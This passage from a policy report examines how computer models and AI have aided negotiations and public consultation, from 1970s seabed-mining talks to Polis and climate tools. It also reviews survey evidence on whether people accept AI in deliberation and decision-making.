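The best-known early case at the global level is a computer model of seabed mining from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used in the 1970s at the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea. States there had to agree on what mining companies should pay for a site on the ocean floor. According to "Getting to Yes" (1981), by Roger Fisher and William Ury, India, speaking for developing countries, proposed an initial fee of 60 million dollars per site, and the United States wanted none. The model showed that a fee of that size, due five years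 before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible, but that companies could afford some initial fee. The delegates gradually came to accept the model, and both sides changed their positions.

States kept all the authority, and any delegate could question the model's assumptions. The model helped because both sides had misjudged the economics. Its forecast settled their disagreement about the numbers and let them change their positions without appearing to give in to each other. But when the treaty was ready in 1982, the new American government under President Reagan refused to sign it, mainly because of its provisions on seabed mining.

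American climate negotiators used C-ROADS, a simulator that the research group Climate Interactive developed with MIT and others, around the time of the 2009 Copenhagen summit. It takes about a second to estimate future warming from countries' emissions pledges. C-ROADS is a set of equations, not a learning system, and it does not propose who should pledge more.

Language technology came later and mostly helps people find documents. The first "global stocktake" under the Paris Agreement, a review of collective progress that ended in 2023, gathered more than 170,000 pages of submissions. One person would need almost three working years to read them at two minutes a page. A small island state, unlike a large delegation, cannot divide that reading among specialists. The non-profit Climate Policy Radar built a machine-learning search tool for these documents that anyone could use. It may have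 narrowed the gap a little, though large delegations could use it too.

A search engine is much more limited than the automated negotiation that Forethought describes. Delegates may well use chatbots to compare drafts or prepare arguments, but states keep such preparations confidential, so published accounts will miss much of this use and other parties will find it hard to contest.

The UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants to put community assemblies and worldwide citizen deliberation at the centre of such talks. The campaign launched a white paper and took part in events around the Geneva meeting. At the end of July it published recommendations for the next dialogue, and it scheduled workshops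 in September to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

AI is the subject of these assemblies, and the campaign's case for them does not depend on AI mediators or facilitators. The campaign wants to give people outside governments and companies a voice in decisions that will affect them. States would still make those decisions, with no duty to follow an assembly's recommendations. Delegates at the 2021 Glasgow climate summit were likewise free to ignore the declaration presented by an earlier Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery.

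### Separating the tool from political will

Separating a tool's effect from the political will of the people who chose it would require a comparison group, and none of these cases has one. Governments that consult the public through Polis may be the ones that already wanted to listen.

Suppose a country holds 100 consultations, and in half of them the minister is willing to act on the result. Willing ministers act 80 percent of the time and unwilling ones 20 percent, whatever software they use. If willing ministers choose Polis for 40 of their 50 consultations and unwilling ministers for 10 of theirs, ministers will act on 34 of the 50 Polis consultations and 16 of the 50 others.

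| | Consultations | Followed by action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Polis | 50 | 34 | 68% |
| Without Polis | 50 | 16 | 32% |

In this example, Polis appears to double the rate of action but has no effect. vTaiwan's figure of 80 percent has the same weakness, and it also lacks a second row for comparison.

Following a decision step by step gives somewhat better evidence. In the ride-hailing case, ideas that won support in the survey reappeared in the meeting and then in the regulation, so the survey probably influenced the text. But California's regulator introduced insurance requirements and background checks for ride-hailing in 2013 without Polis, so Taiwan's ministry might have written similar rules after an ordinary hearing, perhaps more slowly or with more resentment from taxi drivers.

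Trends over time can also mislead. Rama reports that the share of Albanian tenders without open competition fell from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. Nearly all of that fall must have come from other reforms, because Diella did not exist for most of the period and the new procurement system does not exist yet. If the figures improve again once the new system is running, the government will be tempted to credit the AI. The figures might also improve while corruption continues, because a group that controls several companies can submit several bids.

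For routine decisions, a government could get better evidence by choosing at random where to use a system. A ministry planning 40 similar consultations could run 20 with Polis and 20 with its usual method, then compare how many led to a change in the rules and whether the people affected accepted it. Albania could introduce its system in randomly chosen purchasing offices first and have outside auditors inspect contracts in all offices, including those without it. Neither design would work for a climate treaty, because all states share one atmosphere, which leaves no comparison group, and the states that sign up are those that want an agreement.

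## Surveys of what people will accept

States and citizens that distrust a coordination aid can decline to use it. For the aid to work, each party must also expect the others to trust it. In the six-player collective-risk game, for example, an AI adviser that advises everyone to pay a fair share helps only if the players are fairly confident that the others will follow the advice too.

Acceptance alone does not make a procedure legitimate, because people can accept a result for bad reasons, as Albanians might if they thought Diella was a real minister. Surveys can show whether people would use an aid, but not whether they should.

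### Willingness to join a discussion run with AI

The most direct evidence comes from Germany. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, drawn at random from a list of twelve. Three of the descriptions, chosen at random, said that AI did the task, and the other three said that people did.

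| Kind of work | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and topics | Selecting a balanced set of participants, identifying topics |
| Information and arguments | Summarising contributions, highlighting key arguments, mapping arguments to find agreement, aggregating opinions |
| Moderation | Checking facts, flagging disruptive behaviour, analysing tone and authenticity |
| Facilitation | Engaging people with game-like features, translating, presenting opposing views through role-play |

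After each description, respondents rated how interested they thought they would be in joining such a session if given the chance, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated the quality of the process by agreeing or disagreeing with five statements, such as "I trust this process".

Willingness to take part was 0.30 points lower on a seven-point scale when AI did the task, about 3.8 compared with 4.1. Ratings of quality were 0.29 points lower. Both effects are small (0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations), but the sample was large enough to measure them precisely. Each extra point of interest in politics, also on a seven-point scale, went with 0.13 points more willingness to take part, so having AI do the task made about as much difference as 2.3 points less interest in politics.

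People were especially hesitant about AI that handles information and arguments, as the Habermas Machine does and as language models now do when they summarise Polis results. They rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had not planned to compare individual tasks, and the results surprised them because researchers tend to see summarising and mapping arguments as the most promising uses of AI.

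Income and education made no detectable difference to people's interest, and general attitudes to technology did not change the penalty for AI. The penalty did vary with four measures specific to AI: belief in its benefits, worry about its risks, how often people used it, and how strongly they believed it could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour. The effects below are calculated from the published coefficients, with "more" and "less" meaning one standard deviation above and below the average.

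| Respondent | Change in interest when AI does the task |
|---|---|
| Average on all four measures | −0.30 |
| More worried about AI's risks, otherwise average | −0.47 |
| Less worried about AI's risks, otherwise average | −0.13 |
| Less favourable to AI on all four measures | −0.77 |
| More favourable to AI on all four measures | +0.17 |

Announcing that AI will help run a consultation could therefore change who takes part, as well as how many people do. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide", separate from the familiar ones based on education and class. It would do the most damage in a consultation about AI itself, because the people with the strongest objections would be the least likely to take part.

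The experiment compared AI with human moderators but did not offer a combination of the two. This may matter, because an earlier German experiment found that people considered AI in public administration more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them (Starke and Lünich 2020, as reported in the 2025 review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*). Respondents also did not have to choose between an AI summary and no summary, which may be the only options for a ministry that receives 100,000 comments.

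### Trusting a chatbot more than a politician

A widely repeated figure seems to suggest the opposite. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The index draws on surveys of about a thousand people at a time across dozens of countries.

This figure is uncertain. In a review of the same year, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports 58 percent for a different claim, that AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than local elected representatives. But Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, puts agreement that AI could make better decisions than "government representatives" at 37 percent. People may think worse of local politicians than of national ones, but a 21-point gap is large, and the use of 58 percent for two different claims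 suggests that one of the descriptions is wrong.

Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the finding another way, as "thirty percent more people" trusting their chatbot than their representative. These descriptions don't all mean the same thing. If 58 of 100 people trust chatbots and 28 trust their representatives, the difference is 30, but the number who trust a chatbot and not their representative could range from 30, if everyone who trusts a representative also trusts chatbots, to 58, if nobody trusts both.

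The wording of the questions matters too. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* asks people how much they trust chatbots to act in their best interests, but how much they trust AI companies to do what is right. Agnew reports that 15.5 percent distrust chatbots and 36.9 percent distrust the companies. Some of that gap may come from the different standards, since a product can serve its user well while its maker treats others badly.

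Trust in a personal chatbot is also weak evidence of trust in a mediator. A skipper may rely on a chatbot to write an appeal against a cod quota because it is helping only that skipper, but a system that divides the cod among many people has to give some of them less than they want.

### Advising and deciding

The Collective Intelligence Project asked more directly about advice and decisions in a later round, with 1,103 people in 69 countries.

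| Opinion | Share |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| For community decisions, would most like AI to help them understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| For community decisions, would most like a human to decide on their behalf | 8.4% |
| For community decisions, would most like an AI to decide on their behalf | 3.7% |
| Comfortable with AI representing their arguments | 26.6% |
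| Comfortable with AI attending a meeting in their place | 9.5% |
| AI should help find common ground "whenever it might be useful" | 38.0% |
| Would base new policy or rules on common ground that AI had identified | 13.5% |

The number of people who thought AI could decide better was about ten times the number who wanted it to decide for them. These answers are consistent if people distinguish being good at deciding from having the right to decide, as many apparently do. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence. One of the most popular explanations was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

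These answers favour human-AI coupling over full delegation, but not necessarily over existing governments. Only 8.4 percent wanted another human to decide for them, which is how representative democracy works, so some respondents who rejected AI decisions may object to anyone else deciding for them. Respondents were also thinking about their communities, where they could plausibly attend a meeting. Their answers may not apply to global decisions, such as those made at climate summits, which few people expect to attend.

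Support for AI is higher when the question is worded more favorably. In *Democracy and AI*, 28 percent said AI should be able to set aside existing rules or overrule the people in charge "if it calculates a better outcome". That wording requires respondents to assume the outcome would be better, without specifying who decides what counts as better.

Unlike the Germans, these respondents often preferred AI help to human help. For decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8 percent chose AI assistance and 28.0 percent chose human assistance. The samples may explain much of the difference. The project recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 67 percent were under 35. The project warns that its surveys are not nationally representative. The kind of help also differed. An assistant that explains a budget to one resident has less influence over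 other residents than a system that summarises what everyone said.

Even people who want humans to make the decisions may doubt that governments will ensure this. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey across OECD member countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Respondents answered a question about government agencies' future use of AI: "how confident are you that they will achieve the following outcomes?"

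| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final authority in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

Many citizens want a government to promise that a person will stay in charge, but only 37 percent expect it to keep that promise. Another 36 percent were not confident that it would, and the rest were neutral or did not know. Thirty-five percent of respondents were not confident of any of the six outcomes. Governments could give those who don't expect the promise to be kept, or are unsure, something to check by publishing records of when and why officials rejected the system's advice.

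### Regional differences and an aid for all states

Attitudes also vary by region. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, finds that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more excited about products and services that use AI, and more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks. People in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous. Across all 32 countries, excitement and nervousness are nearly equally common, and many people feel both.

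An AI mediator for climate talks would also face the objection that AI itself harms the environment. Ipsos found that 49 percent of people think AI's potential benefits outweigh its environmental harm and 39 percent disagree. Disagreement is more common in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, whose governments would be expected to pay much of the cost of a climate agreement.

These differences matter because UN climate talks work by consensus. If each of 200 states were 99 percent likely to accept an AI mediator, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all would accept it would be about 13 percent. Refusals would probably cluster, since governments with similarly nervous voters face similar pressure. Clustering makes unanimous acceptance more likely, but also means a whole region could refuse at once.

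One way around this is to make the aid optional. States could submit proposals prepared by people or by AI, and all of them would then negotiate over the same text. But a delegation that refused AI help would examine fewer of the possible packages and might get a worse deal, so its government would be under pressure to use AI despite its voters' caution.

Whether people accept an AI mediator may depend as much on who runs it as on the technology. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey of 25 countries, found that more people trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trust the United States or China, where the leading models come from. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in seven countries judged hypothetical rules for AI and generally preferred international collaboration to national authority, and public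 governance to self-regulation by companies. People might therefore resist a mediator less if an international public body ran it than if an American or Chinese company did. This is an inference, because both studies were about who should regulate AI, not who should use it to broker a treaty.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France between 2022 and 2025, though both shares remained lower than in parts of Asia and Latin America. Ipsos says that attitudes shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT was introduced, and have changed little since.

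### What experts expect to happen to human agency

Experts are also worried, though their answers are opinions, not measurements. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 4,000 technologists, academics, policy professionals and others to answer questions between December 2025 and February 2026. According to the center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, 386 people responded, and invitees could pass the link on. The sample was not random, and 62 percent of those who gave a location were in North America. People with strong views about AI were probably more likely to reply.

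Eighty-two percent of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. Asked about the period in which they expected this larger role, 56 percent thought AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. That phrase covers everything from a weather forecast to a compulsory fishing quota, so the figure does not show how many of them expect people to lose control.

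Many respondents also wrote essays, and the Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that their greatest worry was the loss of human agency. They feared that AI would narrow people's options without their noticing and leave them unable to contest the results. The essay question may have encouraged such answers, because it was about resilience, vulnerabilities and coping. About a quarter of the essay writers who described their methods had used a language model for at least some of the work.

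Many of the experts predicted that most people would accept AI's influence passively. If they are right, future surveys could show high acceptance of AI in public decisions because people have stopped asking who makes those decisions.

### Reluctance before use and approval afterwards

People who have used these systems are often more positive about them than people who have only read about them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) contrasts the German experiment, in which participants saw no AI-written text, with the Habermas Machine study, whose participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators.

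Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more supportive, but point out that most people have no such experience when they decide whether to join, so first impressions determine who takes part. Their data also suggest that ordinary familiarity with AI would not be enough. Compared with never using AI, using it very often reduces the 0.30-point penalty by only about 0.18 points and leaves ratings of quality practically unchanged.

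Experience does not always make people more accepting. Participants in the charity experiment preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, but most people who had sent a program to play the collective-risk game wanted to play for themselves next time. Both preferences fit the survey answers, in which people welcomed help but resisted being replaced.

Some of the gap may also arise because people put off by AI stay away and are never surveyed. Suppose 100 residents would attend a consultation with human moderators, but only 80 come when the invitation mentions AI. If 60 of them say afterwards that they would choose AI again, the organisers can report 75 percent approval without having asked the 20 who stayed away. A town could measure how many people AI deters by mentioning it in a random half of its invitations, as long as it told the other invitees before the discussion began and let them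 leave.
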